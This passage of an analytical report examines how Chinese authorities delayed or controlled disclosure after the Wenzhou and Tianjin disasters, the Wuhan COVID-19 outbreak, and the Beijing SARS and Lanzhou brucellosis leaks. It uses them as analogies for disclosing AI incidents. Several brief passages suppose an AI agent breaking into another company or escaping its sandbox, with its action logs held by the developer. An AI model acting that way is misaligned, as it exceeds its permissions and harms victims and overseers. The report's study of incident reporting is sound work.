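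Wenzhou fits the theory reasonably well. Bitter criticism of the railway ministry circulated on Weibo, and the stricter ban on newspapers came after victims' families began demanding answers and just before the seventh-day features would have appeared. The order to lawyers is also easier to understand as an attempt to keep the families from organising. But the theory was based on social media posts, and a ban on newspaper investigations goes well beyond stopping protests.

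Tianjin is a more mixed case. The deletions of posts about the local media's silence fit the exception for criticism of the censors. The deletions of posts about Ruihai's connections fit less easily, because a post about who owned a warehouse does not urge anyone to protest. If the censors had treated the whole disaster as a possible cause of protest, they should also have deleted posts about dead fish and traffic, and they mostly didn't. But the 14 rumour topics account for at most 211 of the 800 deleted posts. Some of the others may have been about residents or bereaved families gathering, and most deletions should be of such posts if the theory is right.

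### From the event to its causes

In both disasters, the central government and the public learned of the event almost at once, but information about the causes took much longer to come out.

| | Wenzhou | Tianjin |
|---|---|---|
| Minister from Beijing at the scene | about 16 hours | about 5½ hours |
| First substantial official information | 5 days (signal flaw) | 5 days (types and amount of chemicals) |
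| Full report | 158 days | 177 days |

The reports on both disasters appeared within the six months that the 2007 accident regulation allows. They were detailed and named senior people, but public attention had moved elsewhere by the time they came out. Until then, the authorities decided which causes the media could discuss.

An AI failure that stopped a payment service or a city's traffic lights would probably follow this pattern. Officials would have to admit the breakdown, but could still call it a power cut or a routine software fault. Few people outside the AI company could check that explanation, whereas at Wenzhou bystanders photographed the excavators and the signal's designers could see what had gone wrong. A company or ministry with a flagship project to protect would have the same motive to hide the cause as the railway ministry had, and a better chance of doing so.

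Journalists had less freedom to report on Tianjin than on Wenzhou. The government had started a campaign against online rumours in 2013, and in the month of the explosions the legislature made spreading false disaster reports a crime. State media still revealed within about a week that Ruihai had operated without a licence and that its real owners had hidden behind other people's names. But these revelations concerned a private company and its local friends, while the press in 2011 had attacked a national ministry.

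The later crackdown on economic journalism left journalists even less room to report. In Zhengzhou in 2021, the death toll was corrected only under pressure from higher officials.

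## Wuhan, 2019–2020: why the warning system failed

In March 2019 Gao Fu, the director of China's national disease control centre, said he was "very confident" that the country would not have another outbreak like SARS, because its surveillance network was so good. That July more than 8,200 officials took part in an online outbreak drill. Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, had leading hospitals and a virology institute whose scientists had studied coronaviruses for years. COVID-19 broke out there at the end of the year, but the authorities did not tell the public until 20 January 2020 that it spread from person to person.

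Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reconstructs those weeks in his book *Wuhan* (2024). *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024) sets out its findings day by day.

### The first patients and the notices of 30 December

The first patient in the official record fell ill on 8 December, though doctors recognised the case only in retrospect. On 16 December Ai Fen, a senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient with a high fever that no medicine brought down. On 24 December doctors sent a sample from a pneumonia patient to Vision Medicals, a private laboratory. By 27 December the laboratory had sequenced most of the genome of a new coronavirus strikingly similar to SARS. It shared the data with Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, according to Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*,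 a collection of Associated Press investigations.

Several hospitals reported unexplained pneumonia to their local disease control centres that same day. On 29 December Dr Zhang Jixian and her hospital reported seven cases, three of them in one family, to the city and provincial health commissions. According to Yang's timeline, none of the three had a known link to the Huanan seafood market, where most of the early patients worked or shopped. *COVID-19*, the report of an international inquiry by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes what is probably the same family, but says that the mother had been to the market and her husband and son had not. In either account, the market could not directly explain at least two of the illnesses.

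On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices telling them to report patients with pneumonia of unknown cause to the commission and to keep the matter secret. Local disease control centres had counted 25 cases by then. A later study by the national disease control centre found 104 cases in December, 15 of them fatal.

Somebody leaked the notices online within hours. The next afternoon, with approval from Beijing, the commission published its first statement. It acknowledged 27 cases of viral pneumonia, seven of them severe, but did not mention a coronavirus.

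### How the cases stayed out of the network

Doctors should have entered these patients in the direct reporting network as pneumonia of unknown cause. They had rarely used that procedure even in quiet years, so habit probably explains some of the failure. Wuhan's doctors did report their patients to the local disease control centres, but the information stopped there or went to the city and provincial authorities. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy head of the national centre who had helped set up the network, was surprised to learn that nobody had used it in December.

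According to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald, hospitals answered to the local Party bureaucracy, and over the years many had started checking with local health officials before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. The notices of 30 December made this practice official by telling hospitals to report their cases to the city commission.

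Gao Fu learned of the outbreak by accident on the evening of 30 December, when he saw the leaked notices in online group chats, according to Yang's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020). He phoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre and learned that the city had far more cases than the number that should have triggered a report. He alerted the National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, and its experts were in Wuhan the next day. In later announcements, the national centre wrote that it had "learned of" the outbreak and avoided claiming that Wuhan had told it.

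Hospitals finally entered some cases on 3 January. That day an official from a district disease control centre told the doctor who handled infection reports at Wuhan Central Hospital to wait for notice from superiors before reporting cases. A leaked hospital document describes the approvals that cases needed in the following days, mainly from the city and provincial health authorities. It identifies the district official as having passed on the instruction, but doesn't identify who first gave it.

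One hospital, Zhongnan, used the network anyway and entered two cases on 9 January. The system confirmed receiving them, but they then disappeared from it. The national centre's internal bulletins recorded no new cases from Wuhan between 5 and 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals there and elsewhere. Kang could not determine whether local officials had failed to report the cases or national officials had failed to record them.

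### The case definition

The investigators also decided who counted as a patient. On 30 December a joint team from the city and province defined a case as someone with pneumonia who had been exposed to the seafood market, or a family member of such a person. The city's criteria of 3 January required a visit to the market or close contact with a patient who had been there. From 4 January, only patients who had been exposed to the market could transfer to Jinyintan, the city's main hospital for infectious diseases. Others with the same symptoms stayed in general hospitals.

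This definition made it very hard to see that the disease was spreading between people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 of the first 100 patients have a link to the market and 40 do not. Officials count only the 60, so every case they see has a market link, and infected animals seem to explain them all. They close the market, as Wuhan did around New Year. A week later 200 more people are ill, but none of them has been to the market or knowingly met anyone who had, so the official count stays at 60 and the outbreak appears to be over.

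The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response cites two studies that linked only 55% to 66% of the early laboratory-confirmed cases to the market. Confirming a case required a positive test and then sequencing in Beijing. The official total fell from 59 on 5 January to 41 on 11 January, when the city began to publish only laboratory-confirmed infections and announced that nobody had newly fallen ill since 3 January.

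In Andrew Peaple's interview *Dali Yang* (2024), Yang says some leading experts wanted a narrow case definition because it was flu season and a wider one would have meant testing too many people. They had reason to worry, since a large number of reports about H7N9 bird flu had strained China's laboratories in 2013. But there were still fairly few cases, and the laboratories could have tested a sample of patients without a market link. Yang thinks the experts were also relying on their experience of SARS, which had come from animals.

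Officials could make the same mistake with AI incidents. If a regulator counted a break-in only when the victim could prove that an AI agent had carried it out, most victims would not qualify, and a low total would seem to confirm that such attacks were rare.

### Ai Fen and Li Wenliang

On 30 December Ai Fen received a patient's laboratory report that named a SARS coronavirus. She sent a picture of the report to another doctor, and the picture spread quickly among medical staff in Wuhan. It reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at her hospital, who told a group chat of former classmates that there were SARS cases from the seafood market.

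The city health commission and the hospital reprimanded Li early the next morning for spreading false rumours. The police later made him sign a promise not to do it again. Other doctors received warnings too. The Critic's *How not to investigate the origins of Covid* quotes a reprimand that called its recipient "a sinner affecting Wuhan's stability and unity" and accused them of disregarding the city's progress since it hosted the World Military Games in October.

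On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia. National television broadcast the news on 2 January, which frightened doctors throughout the city. The Supreme People's Court later questioned the decision to punish them. The supposed rumour, that the disease was SARS or something like it, was closer to the truth than the city's own statement. An international committee later named the virus SARS-CoV-2 over the Chinese government's objections.

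Li went back to work, caught the virus and died of it. The announcement of his death on 7 February caused an outburst of public grief and anger. By then people across China had been largely confined to their homes for two weeks, and cases in Wuhan were still rising steeply. They knew that the police had silenced Li, and that without that they could have had his warning weeks earlier. Peaple reports that many saw him as a martyr, partly because his hospital's managers had tried to stop doctors from wearing masks.

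The central government sent investigators to Wuhan to look into Li's treatment. They blamed a local police station for reprimanding him improperly, and the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. The investigators did not establish who had kept the cases out of the reporting network or why national television had publicised the punishments.

Ai survived. She told a Chinese magazine that she regretted not having shouted louder.

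### The genome

On 1 January an official of the National Health Commission told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any test results or conclusions about the outbreak. The institute had the virus's whole genome a day later. On 3 January the commission ordered laboratories, in a confidential notice, to destroy their virus samples or hand them to designated institutes, and to publish nothing without permission.

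The commission had plausible reasons for the order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown virus and to have four state laboratories check one another's results. Chinese law already required approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses. The risk of an accidental release is a good reason to control samples, but a published genome sequence cannot infect anyone. Accuracy is a better reason for the ban on publishing. During SARS, China's chief virologist had wrongly blamed chlamydia, and a false sequence would have misled laboratories around the world.

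That argument became weaker as the results came in. The national disease control centre had its own sequence by 3 January, the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences had one by the 5th, and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai finished another on the 5th. Zhang submitted his to GenBank, an American database, where it waited for review, and warned the commission that the virus was similar to SARS and probably infectious. The government said nothing about a new coronavirus until the Wall Street Journal reported its discovery on 8 January. State media confirmed the report the next day, but the authorities did not release the genome.

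Zhang published the sequence on a website for virologists on 11 January. The government laboratories worked overnight and released their own sequences on the 12th. Health officials temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory the same day. ABC News' *Toxic*, a later Associated Press investigation, found that as early as 6 January, officials in Beijing had already closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus.

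The public waited nine days for a sequence that a state laboratory already had. In Thailand, the virologist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee had sequenced part of the genome of a virus from a sick traveller by 9 January, but she could not prove that it was the Wuhan virus because China had published nothing to compare it with. After Zhang released the sequence, she found a perfect match. Kang estimates that about 600 people caught the virus during the week's delay.

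Career incentives contributed to the failure alongside political control. People familiar with the national centre told Kang that it promoted staff for publishing in prestigious journals, and that its researchers wanted to be first. These researchers therefore stood to benefit from an order that silenced competing laboratories.

In 2024 a US House committee revealed that a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences had sent a nearly complete sequence of the genome to GenBank, a US database, on 28 December 2019, two weeks before Zhang's release. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, received none and never published the sequence. It had reached the United States before Gao Fu knew of the outbreak, but nobody there recognised its importance. Bureaucratic routine rather than censorship kept it unpublished at first, although the order of 3 January would have discouraged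 the scientist from replying.

### What China owed the World Health Organization

Governments revised the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, after SARS. Local health workers must report unusual disease or deaths at once, and the national authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If they conclude that it may be an international emergency, they have another 24 hours to notify WHO. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions:

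- It has a serious effect on public health.
- It is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries.
- There is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

If Wuhan had told Beijing on 27 December, when several hospitals reported their cases, the 72 hours would have ended on 30 December. The 72 hours ended on the evening of 2 January if they are counted from Gao's call to the commission on the evening of 30 December. Chinese officials first briefed WHO on 3 January and reported 44 cases. Beijing was therefore at most about a day late, and perhaps not late at all, since the deadline depends on when its officials decided that the outbreak qualified.

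WHO already knew by then. On the morning of 31 December a Chinese business site reported on one of the leaked notices. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the media reports and e-mailed WHO to ask for information. ProMED, a website that monitors outbreaks, posted a machine translation of the article, which WHO's scanning system picked up. That afternoon WHO's office in Beijing noticed the Wuhan commission's public statement. WHO asked China for details the next day.

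The Chinese government has repeatedly said that it reported the outbreak to WHO immediately. The New York Times wrote that the government informed WHO's Beijing office on 31 December. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had access to WHO's internal correspondence, found that news of the outbreak reached WHO that day only by the three routes above, and all three began with information that was already public.

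Getting information after the first notice was the harder problem. In recordings of internal meetings in January, WHO officials complained that they could not get details about patients or judge how easily the virus spread. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said the authorities were sharing news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies chief, thought China was providing the minimum the law required. WHO praised China's openness in public, apparently hoping to get more information. It cannot enforce the regulations, or investigate inside a country without permission, and experts told Kang that Beijing might have expelled it if it had pushed harder.

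### Private alarm and public reassurance

In the first weeks of January, what health officials told one another and what they told the public grew further apart.

| Date | Inside the system | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 January | Zhang warns the National Health Commission; the national centre raises its emergency level to the second highest | "No clear evidence" of spread between people |
| 11–12 January | A team in Shenzhen finds the virus in six members of one family; its leader later says he told disease control centres at every level | An expert whom Beijing had sent to Wuhan calls the outbreak "preventable and controllable" |
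| 14–15 January | The commission tells provinces to prepare for a pandemic; the centre moves to its highest level | The risk of sustained spread between people is "low" |
| 18 January | New confidential guidance admits that cases without a market link are increasing | Wuhan announces four new cases |

The national centre had no authority to warn the public, and when it first raised its emergency level, it kept this secret even from many of its own staff.

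On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a patient who had travelled from Wuhan. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials. According to a memo that Kang obtained, he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and said that clusters of cases suggested the disease might be spreading between people. The meeting was meant to convey instructions from Xi Jinping and other leaders, but the memo does not describe them. The commission then sent the provinces 63 pages of guidance marked not for public disclosure. On 15 January Li Qun, whom the national centre had just put in charge of preparing its emergency plans, told state television that the risk of sustained transmission was low.

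Wuhan meanwhile held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began to travel for the Lunar New Year. On 19 January a new team of experts, including Zhong Nanshan, a doctor known for his work on SARS, left Wuhan convinced that the situation was grave. The next evening Zhong announced on television that the disease was spreading between people and that 14 medical workers had caught it. Xi made his first public comments the same day. At about 2.30 a.m. on 23 January the city announced that it would close its exits at 10 a.m., and about 500,000 people left before they closed.

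The delays below start on 27 December, when several hospitals reported their cases and Vision Medicals identified the virus.

| Who learned | That there was an outbreak | That it probably spread between people |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 3 days (30 December, from leaks) | 9 days (5 January, from Zhang) |
| Public | 4 days (31 December) | 24 days (20 January) |
| WHO | 4 days from public sources, 7 from Beijing | about 24 days (20–21 January) |

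News of the outbreak spread much faster than news of SARS had, but the information people most needed to protect themselves took over three weeks to reach them.

### Local concealment, central delay or honest uncertainty

Beijing blamed Wuhan and Hubei, dismissing two health officials and later the Party secretaries of the city and province. The blame seems largely fair for December, when local authorities had the cases and the laboratory results and chose to handle the outbreak themselves. Yang mentions several motives, including the economy, the good mood after the Military Games and the annual political meetings that Wuhan and Hubei held in early January, during which the media normally avoid bad news.

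Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said that he could disclose information only with authorisation. That was a reasonable defence for not informing the public, since a city could not announce an epidemic on its own authority. The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020) argues that the law relied too heavily on national experts. But Zhou's defence does not apply to the reporting network, which Wuhan could use without permission.

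Local concealment also can't explain what happened after 31 December, when national experts were in the city. The National Health Commission approved the first public statement, silenced the laboratories and kept its pandemic warning secret. Michael Swaine, who studies Chinese crisis management, is less critical of the central government. He concludes that it mostly followed established procedures, though the initial reporting was a major exception involving both local and central authorities. The Independent Panel's interim report found that both levels of government could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

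Some of the hesitation was in good faith. In December, the evidence that the virus spread between people was inconclusive. Some researchers at the national centre thought it behaved like MERS, a related disease that passes less easily between people, because of an unusual protein on the virus and the lack of new cases. A false alarm could also have damaged public trust in health officials. Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease control agency's China office, thought that the authorities were doing the right things in private and that waiting until 20 January was "not an unreasonable delay".

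But the experts were uncertain partly because officials had kept the evidence from them. Doctors couldn't report patients who had no link to the market, so the national team saw no new cases and concluded that the outbreak was under control. *Wuhan*, Ran's review of Yang's book, summarises Yang's similar argument that political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive bias together blocked the flow of information. Uncertainty is a plausible defence for the first few days of January, but a poor one after the 14th, when the commission was privately telling provinces to prepare for a pandemic.

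China's official account is *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, a white paper from June 2020. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises its chronology, which starts with a Wuhan hospital's report to a district disease control centre on 27 December. According to the summary, the city's statement of 31 December advised people to wear masks and avoid crowds, and the commission shared the genome with WHO. The first entry weakens the defence that officials were slow because the disease was new, since it confirms that the alarm reached the authorities three days before Gao read about the outbreak in a chat group.

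One modelling study estimated that acting a week earlier in January could have cut infections by two-thirds, and another estimated that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of China's cases. These estimates depend on officials and the public responding to an early warning as they did to the later one, when the danger was more obvious. Many foreign governments did little for weeks even after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

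### The laws of 2025

China made its most important legal changes only after it abandoned its strict "zero-Covid" controls at the end of 2022. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) suggests that the early mistakes were difficult to examine while the government was still celebrating its success against the virus.

A revised infectious disease law, in effect since September 2025, no longer requires officials to identify the cause of an outbreak before using the strictest controls. A new law on public health emergencies, which followed in November, protects people who report an outbreak from liability. Both laws prohibit concealing outbreaks and interfering with reports. Under new surveillance rules, health authorities must collect signals from many sources, including fever clinics, online sales of medicines and public discussion. Since February 2026,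 the government has offered rewards to whoever first reports a major outbreak.

Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it did COVID-19, especially once the leadership has recognised the danger. He is less confident about the first days of an outbreak. Local health officials still answer to local Party leaders, and reporting bad news can still harm an official's career.

The health authorities are newly interested in monitoring public discussion, but they will have nothing to monitor unless the police and censors leave posts about outbreaks online. In December 2019 Gao learned of the outbreak from leaked notices, not from the official network, and within two days the police were announcing punishments for people who had discussed it online.

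## Leaks from laboratories and vaccine plants, 2004–2025

Doctors at several Wuhan hospitals saw the first COVID-19 patients, and one leaked notice was enough to spread the news. An accident inside a laboratory or vaccine plant has far fewer witnesses, and most of them work for the organisation at fault. The same would be true of a failed test at an AI company, so the closest precedents are the 2004 SARS leak from a national laboratory in Beijing and the 2019 release of bacteria from a factory in Lanzhou.

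### SARS at the virology institute, 2004

The National Institute of Virology in Beijing belonged to the national disease control centre, which also ran the new direct reporting network. A 26-year-old postgraduate student from Anhui province, surnamed Song, worked in one of the institute's laboratories from 7 to 22 March 2004. Colleagues there were working on SARS, though she was studying a different virus. By 25 March she had a fever. She spent 29 March to 2 April in Beijing's Jiangong Hospital with pneumonia, then took the train home to Anhui with her mother, who had come to look after her.

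Nobody suspected SARS. Hospitals across the country had reported daily on SARS cases until 1 April, so this extra vigilance ended while Song was still a patient at Jiangong.

Song's nurse, a 20-year-old surnamed Li, fell ill on 5 April. Doctors treated Li for a lung infection, then suspected tuberculosis, and on 14 April sent her to a Peking University hospital, which put her in intensive care. They asked about contact with SARS patients and found none, because nobody knew that Song had the disease. Then Li's mother and aunt, who had cared for her, developed fevers, and on 19 April Li's chest X-ray suggested SARS. A blood test on 21 April was positive. Beijing's health bureau told the health ministry the next day, according to CIDRAP's *Suspected SARS case reported in Beijing* (2004), and the ministry informed the public and WHO the same day.

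Investigators traced the infection from Li to Song and then to the laboratory, where a 31-year-old colleague had also fallen ill. On 23 April Xinhua reported that the laboratory was a possible source and that the authorities had closed it, according to CIDRAP's *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004). Song's mother had died by then. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reports that seven hospitals had treated or assessed patients on open wards before anyone suspected SARS. The authorities quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui, and the outbreak ended with nine reported cases.

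The public found out 28 days after Song's first fever, but only one day after Li tested positive. A year earlier, the ministry had known about SARS in Guangdong for three weeks before the public did. Most of the delay in 2004 occurred because doctors did not recognise the disease. They worked for hospitals outside the disease control centre, so the laboratory's managers could not stop their report.

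### The infections nobody had noticed

The ministry's investigators tested the laboratory's staff and found antibodies to SARS in two more people, both of whom had been ill in early February, bringing the total to 11. The fullest account is *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006). Its lead author was a deputy head of Beijing's health bureau and had some interest in praising the city's response, but the account is frank about the laboratory.

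The infections most likely came from virus that staff had treated with detergents in a high-security laboratory to make it harmless. Researchers then used it in an ordinary laboratory, where all four infected workers had been. Nobody had checked that the treatment killed the virus, either when the institute adopted the method or for each batch afterwards.

The public learned of the February infections on 1 July, about five months later. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004), published in China Daily, lists the official failings, including the disease control centre's failure to report its researchers' illnesses immediately. It is unclear whether managers kept quiet about the February cases or mistook them for winter flu. Either way, without the April outbreak there would have been little reason to test the staff's blood.

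Song is the only one of the four workers known to have infected anybody. If each laboratory infection had a one-in-four chance of spreading to outsiders, the chance that four separate infections would all stay inside would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Four people are too few to estimate the real odds, but on this assumption the leak could easily have gone unnoticed.

The ministry announced its findings and the punishments on the same day, ten weeks after the first public notice. The disease control centre's director, Li Liming, and his deputy resigned. The ministry also removed the institute's director, his deputy and the head of the department where the infected staff had worked. Radio Free Asia's *Top Chinese Disease Expert Quits Over SARS Outbreak* (2004) reported that Xinhua called the outbreak a "major incident due to negligence".

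Foreign experts had unusually good access. The ministry invited WHO to send a team within days, and a laboratory in Hong Kong confirmed the Chinese blood tests. WHO's spokesman in Beijing said his colleagues had been promised permission to test surfaces, interview staff and read documents (Walgate 2004, *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice*). A joint team entered the institute on 30 April and again on 4 May.

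Even so, WHO depended on the information the ministry gave it. In mid-May, WHO's experts still could not explain how the outbreak had started. In a July statement, reproduced in Infection Control Today's *Investigation China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004), WHO praised the speed of the response but said it had not received all the detailed information. It accepted the untested virus as the most likely cause but could not fully exclude other causes.

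### The Lanzhou vaccine plant, 2019–2020

Brucellosis is a bacterial disease of cattle and sheep that people can also catch. In people it causes fever, headaches and joint pain, and it can become chronic without early treatment. The state-owned China Animal Husbandry Industry Company had a factory in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province in the north-west, that made a brucellosis vaccine for animals.

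From late July to mid-August 2019, the factory used expired disinfectant, which failed to kill the bacteria in the waste gas from its fermentation tanks. The wind carried the bacteria to nearby housing and to the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, part of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences. The company at first covered up the leak, according to Caixin Global's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020).

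Infections came to light in November, about three months after the release ended. *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019* places the first outbreak at the veterinary institute near the factory, followed by cases among other residents. The institute's researchers worked on animal diseases, so they were probably more likely than most people to think of brucellosis when several of them had fevers and sore joints. Their employer also did not answer to the company that had caused the leak.

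The authorities acknowledged the leak in December 2019, and the plant stopped production that month. The number of infections they admitted rose in steps over the following year. Caixin Global calculated that the final total was more than 50 times the number admitted in December, which means the December number was no more than about 210.

| Position on | People tested | Confirmed positive |
|---|---|---|
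| 14 September 2020 | almost 22,000 | 3,245 |
| 5 November 2020 | 55,725 | 6,620 |
| 30 November 2020 | 68,571 | 10,528 |

ABS-CBN News' *China lab leak infects thousands with bacterial disease* reported in September 2020 that health officials had found no sign of the disease passing from person to person. Nearly everyone in the final total must therefore have breathed in the bacteria by the end of summer 2019, and the total rose as more of these cases were found.

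Some of the delay has an innocent explanation, since testing tens of thousands of people takes time and the coronavirus outbreak must have disrupted the work in early 2020. Between September and early November, about 10% of the additional people tested were positive, much as one would expect from a widening search. In the rest of November the share was about 30%, which more testing alone does not explain. A backlog of unconfirmed results may explain part of the increase, because the September figures left out 1,401 people who had initially tested positive.

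The silence between December and September is harder to excuse. In that time, thousands of infected people received no formal diagnosis and missed the period when treatment works best. Caixin revealed this in September 2020. Days later, on the 15th, the city's health commission published the figure of 3,245, according to Caixin Global's *Lanzhou Brucellosis News Wipes Out 248 Million of China Animal Husbandry Value* (2020). The timing suggests that the article forced or at least hastened the announcement, although the city had clearly begun testing before the article appeared.

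The parent company's shares fell nearly 10% on the day of the announcement. Investors had known about the leak since December, but evidently did not know how many people it had infected until the city released the number, even though the company was listed on the Shanghai stock exchange.

Both the company and the city had a financial reason to keep the count low, since each confirmed patient might claim compensation from a state-owned employer. The city proposed a compensation scheme in September. By 5 November only 337 people had accepted it, about 5% of those then confirmed, according to Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory*. By then, eight executives had received serious warnings or other punishments, including removal from their posts. Shine's *Factory raises US$3.8m for victims of disease leak* puts the compensation fund at 25 million yuan in December.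 Shared equally among 10,528 people, that would be about 2,400 yuan each, or $360. But the city kept testing and publishing results after September, which it probably would not have done if its only aim had been to save the company money.

### The records WHO requested on COVID-19

WHO's experts got into the Beijing institute within eight days of the first announcement in 2004. On the origin of COVID-19, WHO was still asking for basic records more than five years after the outbreak. Its expert group on new diseases completed WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) on 27 June of that year. WHO listed three things that it had requested from China and that neither it nor the group had received:

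- hundreds of virus sequences taken from early patients
- fuller details of the animals on sale at Wuhan's markets
- an account of what research Wuhan's laboratories had done and how safely they had worked.

The missing records concern both the markets and the laboratories, so their absence is not evidence for either explanation. The group thought the available evidence suggested an animal origin. Saudi Gazette reported that the group's chair, Marietjie Venter, called the hypothesis of a laboratory accident speculative and said the group could neither confirm nor exclude it without the missing data.

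China's National Health Commission replied on 30 June that it did not accept part of the assessment. It said the group had found no new evidence and had reached no conclusion contrary to the joint WHO-China study of March 2021. It also complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025).

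China's disease control centre did not put genetic data from samples taken at the Huanan market into an international database until 2023, about three years after the market closed. In WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the expert group welcomed the chance to study the data and asked for all the remaining data to be made public. Other governments have also withheld evidence. WHO's director-general said WHO had asked for their intelligence reports on the virus's origin and had not seen them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

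The difference from 2004 is probably due in part to the stakes. Five officials lost their jobs in 2004 after a laboratory's negligence led to 11 infections, and China could present the punishments as proof that it had learned from SARS. Admitting fault for a pandemic that killed millions, whether the fault lay at a market or in a laboratory, would be far more damaging.

### What outsiders could find out for themselves

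Doctors at another hospital identified the SARS outbreak in Beijing, and infections at the research institute next door revealed the brucellosis leak in Lanzhou. The organisation at fault did not make the first disclosure in either case. The delays below run from Song's fever in Beijing and from the first release of bacteria in Lanzhou.

| | Beijing, from 25 March 2004 | Lanzhou, from late July 2019 |
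|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside identified the infection | 27 days | 3 to 4 months |
| First public notice | 28 days | 4 to 5 months |
| Final official count | 98 days | 16 months |

The public notice came soon after the infection was identified in both cities. Once an outside institution had its own laboratory results and patients, the authorities could not easily deny that something had happened. They could still decide how much more to investigate and publish, and the authorities in Lanzhou did far less of both.

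Outsiders could not have found the causes on their own. A doctor treating Li could diagnose SARS, but only someone with access to the institute could discover that its staff had never tested their method of killing the virus. A Lanzhou resident could pay for a blood test but could not inspect the factory's disinfectant or count the other patients. In its three requests about COVID-19, WHO asked for the same kind of evidence, which hospitals, market regulators and laboratories hold and need official permission to release.

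An AI agent's break-in at another company would resemble Song's stay in hospital, because the victim would have its own evidence and perhaps its own experts. If an agent escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment where a developer trains or tests it, but was stopped before it did any damage, the incident would be closer to the February infections, which caused no harm and left no trace outside the laboratory.

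Antibodies remain in the blood, so investigators could still find those infections months later, and could do the same in Lanzhou a year after the leak. The main evidence of an AI agent's behaviour is the record of its actions, which the developer keeps on its own computers and can delete.

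## The law on rumours and state secrets, 2005–2026

An engineer who saw an AI agent break out of its sandbox could copy the log of the agent's actions and post it online. The Chinese authorities would have two main ways to punish the engineer. They could treat the story as a rumour if they judged it false, or they might be able to treat it as a state secret if it was true. Doctors and journalists who disclose an epidemic or an accident without permission face the same two risks.

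### The rumour offence

The Public Security Administration Punishments Law lets Chinese police lock people up for short periods without charging them with a crime. The legislature revised the law in June 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 29 covers people who deliberately disturb public order by spreading rumours or by falsely reporting a danger, an epidemic, a disaster or a police emergency. The normal penalty is five to ten days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140). In lighter cases the police can choose between a fine and up to five days' detention.

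The previous version, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu quoted in October 2025, capped the fine at 500 yuan, did not list disasters separately, and lacked the word "deliberately" before "spreading rumours". Neither version defines a rumour. The addition of "deliberately" should help an engineer who gets a detail wrong in good faith.

The police both investigate and decide these cases. A neighbourhood police station can impose a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, but only police at county level or above can order detention. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* notes that no court is involved at this stage. The police must listen to the accused person's defence, and they can't punish anyone on a confession alone. They must offer a formal hearing before imposing a fine of 4,000 yuan or more, but they don't normally have to hold one before ordering detention. The person can appeal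 or sue afterwards, though ten days' detention may well be over before a judge reads the file.

### When a rumour becomes a crime

More serious cases go to the criminal courts. Two changes made it easier to prosecute people for what they post online. In September 2013 the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecutors issued an interpretation of existing offences, which set numerical thresholds for online defamation. In 2015 the legislature added an offence of spreading false reports about disasters and epidemics.

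| Offence | What the authorities have to show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour offence, police penalty | The person deliberately disturbed public order | 10 days and 1,000 yuan |
| Defamation | The person invented facts about somebody, and the case was serious; 5,000 views or 500 reposts are enough | 3 years |
| "Picking quarrels and provoking trouble" | The person knowingly spread false information online and caused serious public disorder | 5 years in ordinary cases |
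| False reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies | The person knew the report was false, and it seriously disturbed social order | 3 years, or 7 if the consequences were serious |

The defamation thresholds measure only how far a post has spread. A true post is not defamation, however many people read it. But if an engineer wrongly accused a named manager of hiding an accident, the post could pass 500 reposts within minutes, and the engineer could not control how many people shared it.

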